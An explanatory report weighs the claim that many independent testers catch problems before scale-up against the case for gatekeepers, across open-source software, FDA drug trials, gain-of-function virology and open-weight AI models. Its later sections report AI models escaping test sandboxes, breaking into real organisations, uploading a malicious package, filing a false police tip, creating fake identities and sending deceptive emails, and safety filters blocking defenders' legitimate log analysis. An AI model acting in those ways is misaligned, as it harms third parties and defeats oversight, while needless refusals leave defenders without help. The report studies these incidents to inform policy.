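# How far to trust the claim that a scientific community is testing carefully

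## What the claim says and what must be true for it to hold

People who develop a new technology often tell the public that many independent researchers are testing it and will find its problems before it spreads widely. A prominent recent example appears in Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter defending AI models that anyone can download, run and modify. Twenty-five companies and organisations, including Meta, Microsoft and IBM, signed it on 24 July 2026. The background, according to Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026), was a possible US ban on Chinese models of this kind. The signatories argued, among other things, that open release lets "a broad community of researchers and developers" examine the models and find their weaknesses. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a copy of the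 same letter, had more than 270 signatories by 3 August, including Google and OpenAI.

Other fields have their own versions of this claim. In software, the programmer Eric Raymond wrote in *Release Early, Release Often*, a chapter of *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (1999), that "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." In medicine, Theodore Klumpp, a board member of the drug manufacturers' association, told a US House committee in June 1962 that the findings of responsible, qualified clinicians should suffice, according to testimony collected by the Cry Wolf Project. In virology, 36 scientists calling themselves Scientists for Science said in 2014 that they were "confident" that research on dangerous pathogens "can be performed safely", as reported in CIDRAP's *Scientists voice support for research on dangerous pathogens*.

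All of them rely, to different degrees, on diffuse testing, which is checking by many independent people or groups, none of whom is responsible for the whole. The usual alternative is a gatekeeper, a body that can demand tests and withhold permission until the results satisfy it. The two can coexist. Virologists, for example, answer to safety committees in their own institutions, but no single body in the United States oversees all of their work.

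### Scale-up in four fields

The promise to find problems "before it spreads widely" depends on a step this report calls scale-up, after which a thing reaches very many people or nobody can recall it. This step differs from field to field.

Source code is the text programmers write, which a computer turns into a running program. Anyone may read, change and pass on open-source code. Scale-up here means installation on many machines, often as a component inside other programs whose users have never heard of it. Developers can partly reverse scale-up by publishing a corrected version, but each copy stays faulty until someone updates it. Raymond described how Linux, the operating system that Linus Torvalds began around 1991, let users put off scale-up for themselves by numbering its versions so they could tell which release was "stable" and which was newer and riskier.

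Medicines have the most formal procedure. A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before testing it on people. The FDA's *Step 3* describes the three phases of testing that usually follow. Phase 1 takes several months and tests how much of the drug the body tolerates in 20 to 100 people. Phase 2 takes up to two years and several hundred patients; it yields more data on side effects but is too small to show whether the drug helps. Phase 3 takes one to four years and 300 to 3,000 patients, and supplies most of the safety data. About 70% of drugs move on from phase 1, 33% from phase 2 and 25 to 30% from phase 3, so six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter phase 1 get through all three. The FDA can also halt a trial with a "clinical hold", though it seldom does. Scale-up comes with approval and mass prescription,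 so if a company later withdraws a drug, many patients will already have taken it.

*Orphans in the Market*, a history of US policy on drugs for rare diseases, traces the FDA's role as "gatekeeper" to a law that Congress passed in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused birth defects in many countries. Until then, companies could send experimental drugs freely to qualified investigators as long as the label declared them experimental. Since then, according to the FDA's own history, approval has required proof of safety and "substantial evidence" that the drug works.

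The presence of a gatekeeper doesn't settle how much evidence is needed to get past it, because the requirement can change. The FDA's default used to be two well-controlled trials. In February 2026, two senior FDA officials, Prasad and Makary (2026), reduced it to one trial plus confirmatory evidence in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*. The confirmatory evidence can come from animal models or from other drugs of the same class. Former FDA officials objected to how the agency had developed and announced the policy, according to Al-Faruque (2026), in *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026), in *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness*, interprets the follow-up guidance as widening the circumstances in which a single trial is enough.

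In virology the dispute concerns gain-of-function research, which gives an organism a new or stronger ability, and especially experiments that could make a pathogen more dangerous. Laboratories work at one of four biosafety levels, described in the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025). At level 1, staff handle microbes that do not normally make healthy adults ill, typically on open benches. Level 2 is for moderately hazardous agents and adds restricted access and enclosed cabinets for work that could create splashes or sprays. Level 3 is for agents that can cause serious or lethal disease when inhaled. Level 4 is for dangerous agents that spread through the air, often kill, and have no vaccines or treatments. The institution itself chooses the level in consultation with the project's lead scientist.

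In this field, scale-up happens when an infection leaves the laboratory and spreads. Unlike a drug approval or a software release, it happens without anyone deciding on it, except in cases of sabotage. A promise to delay scale-up until the safety results are in therefore has to be a promise to delay the experiment.

An AI model of the kind in the July letter is a file of numbers, called weights, which developers adjust during training until the model behaves usefully. Developers of open-weight models offer the weights for download. According to the OECD's *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models*, more than half of the foundation models (general-purpose models that others build on) on the market in 2025 were open-weight. Anyone who has the weights can also fine-tune them, which means continuing the training on a smaller set of examples they choose. Fine-tuning can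 remove safeguards that the developer trained in.

For these models, scale-up means publishing the weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on how several jurisdictions treat such models, stresses that nobody can recall published weights and that developers share no standard for when to release. The signatories of the July letter accept the point about recall. Most outside testers get the weights only on the day of scale-up, and before then only the developer and the people it invites can examine them. The other fields have this difficulty in a milder form.

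### The four conditions

For the claim to hold for a particular problem, people must look for the problem, find it, and report it to someone who can act. Scale-up must also wait for the result.

Looking, finding, reporting and waiting can each fail while the others succeed. Looking fails when everyone assumes that someone else is doing it. Finding fails when competent people run tests that are too small or of the wrong kind. Torvalds, correcting an early version of Raymond's phrase, said that finding a bug, rather than understanding it, "is the bigger challenge". Reporting fails when the news stays inside the organisation. The Congressional Research Service notes, for example, that some laboratory incidents need not be reported outside the institution where they happened, and that no single repository collects the rest. Waiting fails when the people who control the release hear of the problem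 too late, or hear of it in time and go ahead anyway.

Because each step depends on the ones before it, the chance that all four hold is a product. Suppose that the chance of someone looking in the right place is 0.9. Given that they look, the chance that they find the problem is 0.6; given that they find it, the chance that they report it is 0.7; and given a report, the chance that scale-up waits is 0.8. Then

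0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.3024

or about 30%. The figures are invented for illustration, but the arithmetic does not require the four steps to be independent, since each probability already takes the earlier steps as given. A listener who heard the four numbers one at a time would probably come away reassured. Their average is 0.75.

The example also suggests which improvements matter. If so many people join in that someone is certain to look, the overall chance rises only to 34%. If waiting becomes certain, it rises to 38%. Better methods that raise the probability of finding from 0.6 to 0.9 bring it to 45%. A gatekeeper who could guarantee looking, reporting and waiting would raise it only to 60%, because requiring a test does not make it more sensitive. For four equally likely steps to give a 90% chance overall, each would need a probability of about 97%.

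The 30% is the chance of dealing with an existing problem in time, so the danger may still be small if serious problems are rare. A broken chain also does not always end in disaster, because some problems are mild and others, especially in software, are easy to repair afterwards. The chain is still the right measure of the claim, which is about catching problems beforehand.

Three more terms let us compare the fields. The first is the catch rate, the share of existing problems that testing finds before scale-up. In the example, it is 0.9 × 0.6, or 54%, but only 30% of problems are found, reported and acted on in time. A high catch rate is necessary but not sufficient for the claim to hold.

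Latency is the time between the introduction of a problem and its discovery. Testers catch a problem when its latency is shorter than the time between its introduction and scale-up, and their catch rate is the share of problems they catch. Suppose testers discover problems at a steady rate, with an average latency of two years. If scale-up comes six months after the problems enter, the testers will have found about 22% of them (1 − e^(−0.25)). If it comes after four years, the same testers will have found about 86%. Outsiders who first see a model's weights on the day of publication have no time before scale-up, so their catch rate is zero, however good they are. They may still do much to limit the damage afterwards, but the claim is about catching problems before scale-up.

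The denominator is the total a count must be judged against, such as the number of tests run, people exposed or faults present. Speakers on both sides leave it out. An announcement that hundreds of researchers have examined a product gives no idea of how much of it they covered. The group of experts who opposed Scientists for Science in July 2014 cited more than two accidents a week in US academic and government laboratories, as reported in CIDRAP's *Experts call for risk-benefit talks on lab-modified pathogens*. That figure is hard to interpret without the number of laboratories and the hours worked in them.

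### Tests, good tests and tests that decide

People who say a scientific community is testing carefully tend to conflate three claims: that it is running tests, that it is running them well, and that the results will decide what happens next. Anyone can verify the first from publications, bug reports or lists of registered trials. Judging the second requires an estimate of what the tests missed, which is harder to get. The third depends on who has authority over the decision, however skilled the testers are.

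These three things are separate in drug regulation. A company may be running a trial, and its design may be excellent, but another rule keeps the drug off the market until the FDA has accepted the results. Raymond's phrase covers finding and fixing bugs, but not holding back a release. He wrote openly that Torvalds released quickly even at the risk of unstable code, leaving cautious users to choose the stable version. The signatories of the July letter praise benchmarking and red teaming, in which testers attack a system to expose its weaknesses, but they do not propose that any result should delay a release. The virologists of 2014 came closer, since they could point to committees that review plans before work starts, but they mentioned only that a committee approves a plan or improves it.

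This doesn't mean the speakers are insincere. "We are testing carefully" is probably true in most of these cases. But the claim is about whether tests are being done, and perhaps partly about whether they are good tests, while the listener wants to know about the outcome.

### Agreement among experts and a record of results

When nearly all the experts in a field agree that their colleagues are careful, an outsider should become more confident in the testing only to the extent that the experts would be less likely to agree if the testing were poor. Careful people know how much effort they put in but not what they missed, because a missed problem gives no sign until it causes trouble. A field that catches 50% of its problems can therefore feel much the same to its members as one that catches 90%.

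Suppose experts would vouch for their field 95% of the time if its testers caught 90% of problems, and 85% of the time if they caught 50%. An outsider who starts with even odds between the two catch rates should, on hearing the experts vouch for the field, put the chance of the higher rate at about 53%. Now suppose the outsider instead learns that testers caught eighteen of twenty problems known to have existed before scale-up. That result is more than 1,500 times as probable with a catch rate of 90% as with one of 50%, so almost no doubt remains. If testers had caught ten, the outsider would have been just as sure that the field had the lower rate. Expert agreement could hardly have shown this, because the experts would vouch for the field 85% of the time even at the lower rate.

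People who sign a statement also select themselves, and many of them have work or revenue that depends on the answer, as do many of the companies on the July list. In July 2014, qualified scientists signed opposing statements about the same laboratories within weeks, so an outsider who had read only one would have mistaken one side's view for a consensus.

Expert opinion is still evidence. Experts know which tests exist and which nobody has tried, and for a very new technology their judgement may be the only evidence available. It deserves more weight when it runs against the speaker's interest, as when developers concede that they cannot recall a released model, and when the experts give a number that later events could prove wrong.

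Records contain only the problems that someone eventually found, so they can overstate the catch rate. If testers caught eighteen of twenty known problems and another twenty remain undiscovered, the true catch rate is 45%. The error is worst for young technologies, because problems that take a long time to appear have not yet surfaced. A short clean record may therefore reflect the technology's age more than the quality of the testing.

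## The case for relying on many independent testers

### Raymond's argument and what it assumes

The best-known defence of diffuse testing, Raymond's *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (1997), came out of an experiment. Raymond had believed that software as large as Linux needed a small, disciplined team, and he was surprised that it kept getting better while several thousand part-time volunteers around the world were writing it. To find out whether the method would work for someone other than Torvalds, Linux's creator, he ran his own project, an email program called fetchmail, in the same way and judged it a success.

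Raymond's slogan about eyeballs shortens a more careful claim in *Release Early, Release Often*, that given enough testers and co-developers, "almost every problem will be characterized quickly and the fix obvious to someone." Adding testers takes less coordination than adding programmers. Programmers who write code together must coordinate with one another, and the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the team's size. Ten people make 45 pairs, and 100 people make 4,950. Testers only have to report to one coordinating developer, so 100 testers need 100 lines of communication. Raymond therefore rephrased his law as "Debugging is parallelizable".

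Eric Raymond acknowledged that relying on many testers has three requirements. The testers must differ slightly in how they look at a problem and in the tools they use. Adding people does not make the hardest bug any simpler, but it raises the chance that somebody has the right tools for it. The testers must also select themselves, because someone who has used a program, learned how it works and tried to repair it is likely to send a useful report. Finally, someone must act on the reports quickly. Torvalds sometimes released more than one version of the Linux kernel in a day, which kept testers from wasting time on faults others had already found and rewarded them with visible progress.

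Raymond argued that if his law were false, a system as complex as Linux, altered by so many people, should at some point have collapsed from undiscovered bugs, yet Linux machines ran for months or years without stopping. This is good evidence about bugs that crash computers. Users notice these bugs, so more users do mean more reports. But a security hole doesn't interrupt anyone's work, so someone has to look for it, and long uptimes are weak evidence of how many such holes remain.

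Raymond also compared his law to a finding from sociology that the average opinion of many equally expert observers is more reliable than the opinion of one picked at random. The comparison is loose, because averaging works by cancelling out people's errors, while a search for faults succeeds as soon as one person finds one. But neither method removes an error that everyone shares, however many people take part.

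### The arithmetic of many testers

Suppose 200 people each have a 2% chance of noticing a particular fault, and one person's success or failure has no bearing on another's. The chance that at least one of them notices it is

1 − 0.98^200 ≈ 98%

Each tester would miss the fault 49 times out of 50, yet a lone expert would have to be 98% reliable to match the group. This is the argument's main strength, and it is why people who have watched a large project at work find it so convincing.

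The result depends heavily on each tester's 2% chance of noticing the fault. If that chance were only 0.1%, 200 testers would find the fault 18% of the time, and it would take about 4,000 to get back to 98%.

Shared methods do more damage. Suppose all 200 testers use the same method, and there is a 50% chance that this method cannot detect the fault. Then the chance that someone notices the fault is 0.5 × 98%, or about 49%. Another 200 testers using the same method would raise this to just under 50%, and adding more could never raise it above 50%.

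Using several methods helps when adding testers does not. The table keeps the number of testers at 200 and divides them equally among several methods, each with an independent 50% chance of being unable to detect the fault.

| Methods in use | Testers using each | Chance that someone notices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 49% |
| 2 | 100 | 68% |
| 4 | 50 | 78% |
| 10 | 20 | 84% |
| 200 | 1 | 87% |

In every row, an average of two testers notice the fault. When all the testers use a single method, about four notice it half the time and none notice it the other half. So when many people report the same fault, an outsider should not conclude that they have tested thoroughly, because they may all have been looking in the same place.

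Independent testers need more than separate employers. They need different tools and different ideas about what could go wrong, and they should form their own views before reading anyone else's. They also need separate sources of information, because an error in a developer's documentation or in a shared test environment can mislead all of them. They need to be free to publish, because a tester who must ask the developer's permission may find a fault but not report it to anyone else who could act.

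### The July 2026 letter

Nvidia and the other signatories of the July 2026 letter applied Raymond's argument to AI, using open-source software as their precedent. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, credits Microsoft with organising the letter.

The signatories' case goes beyond the number of testers. They argued that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", and that relying on a few of them creates "a small number of single points of failure". They also argued that open weights let a start-up or university build on an advanced model without training one or paying top prices for every task.

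Power and cost both affect testing, although the signatories mostly discussed them as matters of competition. A research group with a copy of the weights can examine them without the developer's permission, and the developer can't cut the group off if it dislikes the findings. Lower costs let in testers whom a handful of large companies would never have hired, and they are the most likely to bring methods the companies lack.

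The letter also has a security argument. Attackers use advanced AI, so defenders need models that are about as capable to simulate attacks and respond to them.

The signatories also conceded that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse", but argued that prohibition is the wrong response and that protections should address "real and demonstrated harms". This conflicts with the promise to find problems before a technology spreads, because a protection adopted only after a harm is demonstrated comes after release. The software precedent is also weakest here. Ordinary users have every reason to install a corrected version of a program, whereas a person who wants to misuse a flawed model will keep the old copy.

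### LeCun's case for openness

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has defended open models for years, and he values diversity more than the number of testers. In a speech at the United Nations during its 2026 Open Source Week, transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026), he said that people will soon get nearly all their information through AI assistants and that "There is no such thing as an unbiased AI system." If a handful of American and Chinese companies make the assistants, he argued, their biases will affect what everyone else learns, so the world needs many assistants for the same reason it needs many newspapers.

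LeCun proposed that countries, universities and companies jointly train one large open model. Each would keep its own data and share only numerical parameters, and anyone could then adapt the model to their own language and values. He didn't present this as a plan for testing, but it would let people who speak other languages and worry about other failures use the models, and the arithmetic depends on that variety.

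LeCun told the UN audience that the dangers of open release were "very widely overstated", and he compared limits on access to fifteenth-century limits on the printing press. He gave no evidence for this in the speech, but in January 2024 he had cited a RAND Corporation study to Time. By his account, it found that current systems did not make it easier for malicious people to devise biological weapons. He added that "future systems are a different story". For those, his strategy was to open the technology as widely as possible, so that progress would be fast and the "bad guys" would always trail behind. He compared good AI to police and armies, and the interviewer pointed out that these have a monopoly on force, which nobody would have in a world of open models. LeCun replied that many Americans already own very powerful weapons.

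The RAND study covered models that are now almost three years old. Good users can stay ahead of bad ones only if defence keeps up with attack, which is easier for some dangers than others. A company can repair a software flaw within days of learning about it, but a new vaccine takes much longer.

LeCun also gives a reason, which Raymond and the signatories leave out, to expect that scale-up will wait for test results. In 2023, during an argument on Twitter about whether AI could threaten humanity, he wrote that the discussion was premature until someone had a half-credible design for such a system. He added that, at worst, researchers would fail to find a good way to make these systems safe "and we won't deploy them". Fortune (2023) reported that he told journalists in Paris that June, "if you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it."

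In context, this was a claim about catastrophe. LeCun has accepted elsewhere that mistakes with AI may hurt some people, as cars and aircraft have, but he denies that such mistakes could wipe out humanity. He compares AI to the turbojet, which engineers made reliable by gradual refinement. When Time published this comparison, its editors added a note that thousands of passengers had died in the trial and error that led to today's air safety.

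The remark depends on somebody recognising the danger in time and controlling the decision. It fits a single company with a product on its premises better than many companies in a race, where each has to consider that a rival may release first. It is also hard to reconcile with LeCun's support for open release, because a developer can no longer choose not to deploy a model once its weights are online.

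### Closed testing that failed unseen

Several incidents in 2026 gave the signatories evidence for their claim that closed models fail where outsiders cannot see. On 16 July Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the attacker got in through a malicious dataset, collected credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. The staff did not know which model was responsible until five days later, when OpenAI disclosed that several of its own models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and entered Hugging Face's systems.

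Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with leading commercial models, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and the stolen credentials stayed in-house. Fortune (2026) reported that the episode attracted more attention because GLM-5.2 is Chinese and the model that had blocked the requests came from a leading American company.

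This strongly supports the signatories' point about defenders. Hugging Face, which signed the letter eight days later and makes its money from open models, still said that the episode is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". The episode bears on who can respond to an attack rather than who can prevent one, so it doesn't show whether a wider community would have found the problem in OpenAI's models beforehand.

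OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic, another leading developer of closed models, to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs that found three break-ins at real organisations, the earliest in April. Anthropic had told its Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that built the tests, had left them connected. In the most serious case, a model took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 real systems ran it before the repository removed it about an hour later. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by the time of its report had not noticed anything.

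Even this search missed some records, and in September Anthropic reported that they included a fourth break-in, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, examined 9.2 million of them more closely, and found no further case of similar severity. The company acknowledged that its auditing before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". The April break-in went undetected for about three months and the January one for about seven.

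The incidents also show the kind of shared blind spot the arithmetic describes, because two rivals, each testing its own models, hired the same firm and ran into the same error. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also used Irregular, and that its models had also received internet access by mistake during that testing. The exercise's fictional company happened to share its name with a real website, which the models broke into. One of Anthropic's incidents began with the same coincidence.

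A smaller case from the summer shows how long outsiders affected by a test can wait to be told. On 18 July Anthropic had a model invent and carry out sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page belonged to the Philadelphia police, and the model used it to submit a false tip about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police first learned of this 81 days later, when the company told them on 7 October. The police website had marked the message as spam, so no investigator acted on it. The police still called the delay, which they put at two months, "unacceptable", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Anthropic has since switched off live internet access for its internal tests until it can show that its monitoring catches such behaviour.

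Together, these cases make it hard to argue that a closed developer's own testing is enough. The evidence is more credible because much of it comes from Anthropic, which didn't sign the July letter and had nothing to gain from embarrassing itself. The cases also count against LeCun's remark about deployment, because the break-ins happened during developers' pre-release tests. The models harmed real organisations while the developers could still have chosen not to release them.

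They are weaker evidence for open weights in particular. Publishing a model's weights would not have revealed that a contractor had left a private test environment connected to the internet. An outsider needed access to the test records and the set-up to find that out. Anthropic has now given such access to METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, for an initial eight weeks.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has likewise tested closed models with their developers' cooperation. Axios reports that the institute traced 19 improper actions to these models, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The actions included setting up fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub and sending deceptive emails. The institute's researchers cautioned that all 19 came from a few connected behaviours.

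The institute's experience also shows a risk of using many testers that Raymond had no reason to consider, because debugging an email program endangers nobody. The outside testers' own exercises had affected the real world. Adding testers raises the chance of an accident in the same way that it raises the chance of finding a fault. If each of 200 groups ran a dangerous test with a 1% chance of a leak, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%.

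### Who pays for the scrutiny

The oldest reply to Raymond is that allowing people to inspect code does not mean anyone will. A 2006 post on Microsoft's security blog compared an open project with five core developers and 20 users who help with the code to a closed one with 50 developers and 50 paid testers, each project having 500 active users who report problems. Nobody would expect the open project to find and fix more bugs merely because it is open. The post accepted Raymond's original sentence, which calls for a large enough base of testers, but objected to the popular version, which drops that condition.

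He also denied that only open source has many eyes on it. More than a million people, he wrote, had tried a major update to Windows XP before its release. Microsoft was then selling closed software in competition with Linux, so it had a motive for making this argument, as it did when it organised a letter in favour of openness twenty years later. The argument stands regardless of the motive, and it can be tested against the record of open-source software.

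Funding determines how many of the 200 testers in this calculation can test the model. If 200 people have downloaded it but only 20 have the time and equipment to examine it, the chance that someone notices the fault falls from 98% to 33%. If those 20 also share a method with a 50% chance of being unable to detect the fault, the chance falls to 17%.

Raymond's volunteers gave up their evenings and got a better program for their own use. Volunteer testing works less well for a large AI model, which takes expensive hardware to run. It also works badly for dangers to third parties, because someone who tests whether a model would help in an attack doesn't get a better product in return.

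Advocates of openness partly accept this. LeCun told his UN audience that participants in the joint model provide their own resources, and that the work would go faster if governments gave them an incentive. The July signatories asked for public investment in computing power for researchers and in shared evaluation tools. They include some of the world's wealthiest companies, but the letter does not commit any of them to pay for testers.

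## The case for a gatekeeper and for proof

Having many testers helps because only one of them has to notice a fault. People who want a gatekeeper accept this, but point out that one person is also enough to release something dangerous. If twenty groups can each publish a risky model or run a risky experiment, one careless group can do harm even if the other nineteen are careful.

### Best shots and weakest links

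Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, worked out the economics of both situations for public goods, which benefit everyone, including people who did nothing to provide them. Economists had traditionally measured the amount of a public good by adding up what people contribute. Hirshleifer considered two other rules. Under the best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts, as when several laboratories look for the same cure and one success serves everybody. Under the weakest-link rule, only the smallest counts, as when neighbours each maintain one stretch of a dyke and the water comes in at the lowest.

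Finding a fault is close to a best-shot problem, because one clear report helps everyone who uses the product. Holding back a dangerous release is a weakest-link problem, because the public's safety depends on the least careful group.

*System Reliability and Free Riding*, by the economist Hal Varian, applies these rules to computer systems. When people differ in how hard they find it to take care, adding more of them makes a system more reliable if it depends on their total effort, but less reliable if it depends on the smallest effort. This is because a larger group is more likely to include someone who finds it very hard to take care. *The Economics of Information Security*, the Berkman Klein Center's summary of work by Ross Anderson and Tyler Moore, says that a software company should hire more testers, because their efforts add up, and fewer but more competent programmers, because one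 careless programmer can introduce a vulnerability. The equivalent advice for AI or virology would be to welcome many testers and limit the number of groups that can release.

The theory doesn't wholly favour the gatekeeper, though. Hirshleifer also found that voluntary effort falls short by less under the weakest-link rule than under the usual sum, and by more under the best-shot rule, because nobody can leave the work to others when everyone's part is essential. He used this to explain why people behave so unselfishly in disasters. So people may hold back without a gatekeeper, provided they have similar stakes. Where stakes differ, Varian found, the person with the least to gain from care, relative to its cost, sets the level for everyone. Varian's case seems to fit AI better, since the people who release models range from large companies with reputations to protect to individuals who post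 modified versions.

### Twenty groups and one release

Suppose twenty groups could each release something dangerous, and each holds back with probability 0.95. The chance that all twenty hold back is

0.95^20 ≈ 36%

Each group looks reliable by itself, yet at least one will probably release. Each would need to be about 99.5% likely to hold back to give a 90% chance that all of them do.

The same formula describes testing. If each of the twenty groups has a 5% chance of noticing a fault, the chance that at least one notices it is 64%. With forty groups, that chance rises to 87%, but the chance that all of them hold back falls to 13%.

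These figures assume that the groups decide independently. If they all responded to the same evidence in the same way, they would all hold back nearly 95% of the time. Differences in outlook, which help testers find faults, therefore also make it less likely that every group will hold back.

A harmful project can go ahead even if no one involved is reckless or greedy. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, modelled groups that all want what is best for everyone. Each group estimates the value of going ahead, makes a random error, and acts if its estimate is positive. If p is the chance that one group wrongly sees a harmful project as beneficial, the chance that at least one of N groups goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)^N. When the project's true value is −1 and the typical error is 1 on the same scale, p is about 16%, and the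 chance that at least one group goes ahead is about 50% with four groups and 97% with twenty.

Eric Raymond compared diffuse testing to averaging many people's opinions. The average of many estimates gets closer to the truth as the group grows. But in the unilateralist's curse, the most optimistic group is the one that acts, and the highest estimate gets further above the truth as the number of groups grows. One of the paper's historical examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859, expecting them to do "little harm". Many others could have imported rabbits but had not.

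Bostrom and his co-authors suggest several remedies. Groups can share their data before deciding, or hold a vote and abide by it. A group that cannot consult the others can demand a wider margin before acting. In one version of the model, a group should act only if its estimate exceeds 0.54 when there are two groups, or 1 when there are four. They also describe how, in mid-1974, a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until the Asilomar conference of February 1975 produced guidelines. It is evidence that a community can hold back, but it lasted less than a year, and those who complied could expect to resume their work.

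Defenders of diffuse testing can also reply that a published fault changes people's minds. If a report raises every group's chance of holding back from 0.95 to 0.995, the chance that all twenty hold back is about 90%. But if nineteen groups respond that way and the last still has an even chance of going ahead, it is about 45%. So the value of a good report depends largely on how the least cautious group reacts to it.

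### A job that belongs to nobody

Testing is a public good, so everyone who benefits has a reason to leave it to others. Varian's model allows a rough calculation. Suppose twenty companies use the same component, and x units of testing effort find a certain fault with probability 1 − e^(−x). Each company values finding the fault at twice the cost of one unit. A company acting only in its own interest will stop at 0.69 units, which gives a 50% chance of finding the fault, and none of the other nineteen then gains by adding more. If the companies counted the benefit to all twenty, they would pay for 3.7 units and find the fault 97.5% of the time. Adding more companies raises the ideal amount of testing but doesn't change the actual amount.

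Real people are less calculating than the people in this model, as Raymond's volunteers showed. The model describes what to expect when testing is tedious or expensive and brings the tester no credit.

One remedy is to make someone pay for failure. Where safety depends on total effort, Varian recommends a fine equal to the others' losses for the party that could have prevented the failure most cheaply. Where it depends on the weakest link, he recommends that a court set a standard of care and charge whoever fell below it. Both approaches require tracing a failure to a particular party.

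That is hard with open-weight models, according to Stephen Casper, who works on AI safeguards at MIT. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk from late 2025, he said that these models have complex supply chains and that there is no reliable central way to monitor them. Developers also report too little, and too inconsistently, for outsiders to connect their choices with later harm. One company may train a model, another may fine-tune it, a hobbyist may combine the result with a third model, and a start-up may build a product on it. If the product injures someone, each can truthfully say they relied on somebody else's checks.

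Casper said that it is hard to overstate how much open models help by spreading power and making safety research possible. He also said that managing their risks will take a collective effort. But somebody still has to organise and pay for that effort.

A community also cannot make a promise. When Yann LeCun wrote that "we won't deploy" AI systems that prove unsafe, the "we" included companies that had made no such commitment. Critics can at least embarrass a named company for breaking its own published policy, though even this is difficult. In *Beyond the Binary*, Bengüsu Özcan, Alex Petropoulos and Max Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, argue that outsiders can seldom check whether a company followed its policy or whether the policy worked. They note that Meta published its most advanced open models without any public assessment against its own safety framework,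 which did not commit the company to disclose one.

In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel also give an example of one company's caution not binding others. OpenAI postponed its open-weight model gpt-oss in July 2025 to run more safety tests. Its staff deliberately fine-tuned the model to perform malicious tasks, and the company concluded that it was not "substantially" more dangerous than existing models. Within weeks, the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests. They may have tested just as carefully in private, but "we can only take their word for it". OpenAI's own decision also rested on an internal standard that no outsider oversaw.

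### Harm that nobody can undo

The case for demanding proof in advance depends heavily on whether mistakes are reversible. Suppose a safety test takes six months, and society loses 10 units of benefit for each month of delay, or 60 in all. The product has a 5% chance of a serious fault, which the test would find 60% of the time. If the fault would cause 2,000 units of harm, the test prevents 0.05 × 0.6 × 2,000 = 60 units on average, exactly as much as the delay loses. If the maker could recall the product after the first 200 units of harm, the test would prevent only 6 units on average and would not be worth the wait. The numbers are invented, but this reasoning could lead the same person to reasonably support quick releases of software and slow releases of model weights.

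Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, applied this reasoning to AI within days of the July letter. He wants developers to test all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before releasing them. Developers would check whether a model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and whether it fails to pursue the goals they intended. Amodei rejected the signatories' assumption that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He suggested that a capable model might soon help someone make a pandemic virus from widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case, and he argued that testing should settle such questions.

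Anthropic sells closed models, so it could gain from rules that slow competitors who release open ones. Amodei denied wanting a ban on open models, and called open models without dangerous abilities a public good. The tests he proposes would also apply to his own company's products.

A gatekeeper makes the developer show that a product is safe enough before release, as drug companies must before they sell a new medicine in the United States. Otherwise, the product goes ahead unless somebody shows that it is dangerous. Özcan and her co-authors propose that AI developers meet stricter conditions for publishing the weights of more capable models. For the most dangerous models, only verified users with approved purposes might get access. They also warn against treating the lack of a catastrophe so far as evidence of safety, since the first clear sign of danger may come only after a model is public.

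Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, reached a more mixed conclusion in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025). He estimated that releasing open models that could substantially help amateurs make biological weapons would kill about 100,000 people a year on average. Most of that comes from a small added chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which he put at "somewhat more than 0.1%" a year. If such a pandemic killed 30 million people, a 0.1% chance would mean 30,000 deaths a year on average, so 100,000 would require a chance nearer 0.3%. His estimate is a guess, and he says it is very uncertain.

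Greenblatt still thought that releasing such models would probably do more good than harm, because they help independent researchers work on what he considers a larger danger, AI systems escaping human control. He would not campaign for or against their release. But he called it "a unilateral and aggressive action" for a company to make that decision alone instead of leaving it to an impartial and legitimate third party.

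### Objections to gatekeepers

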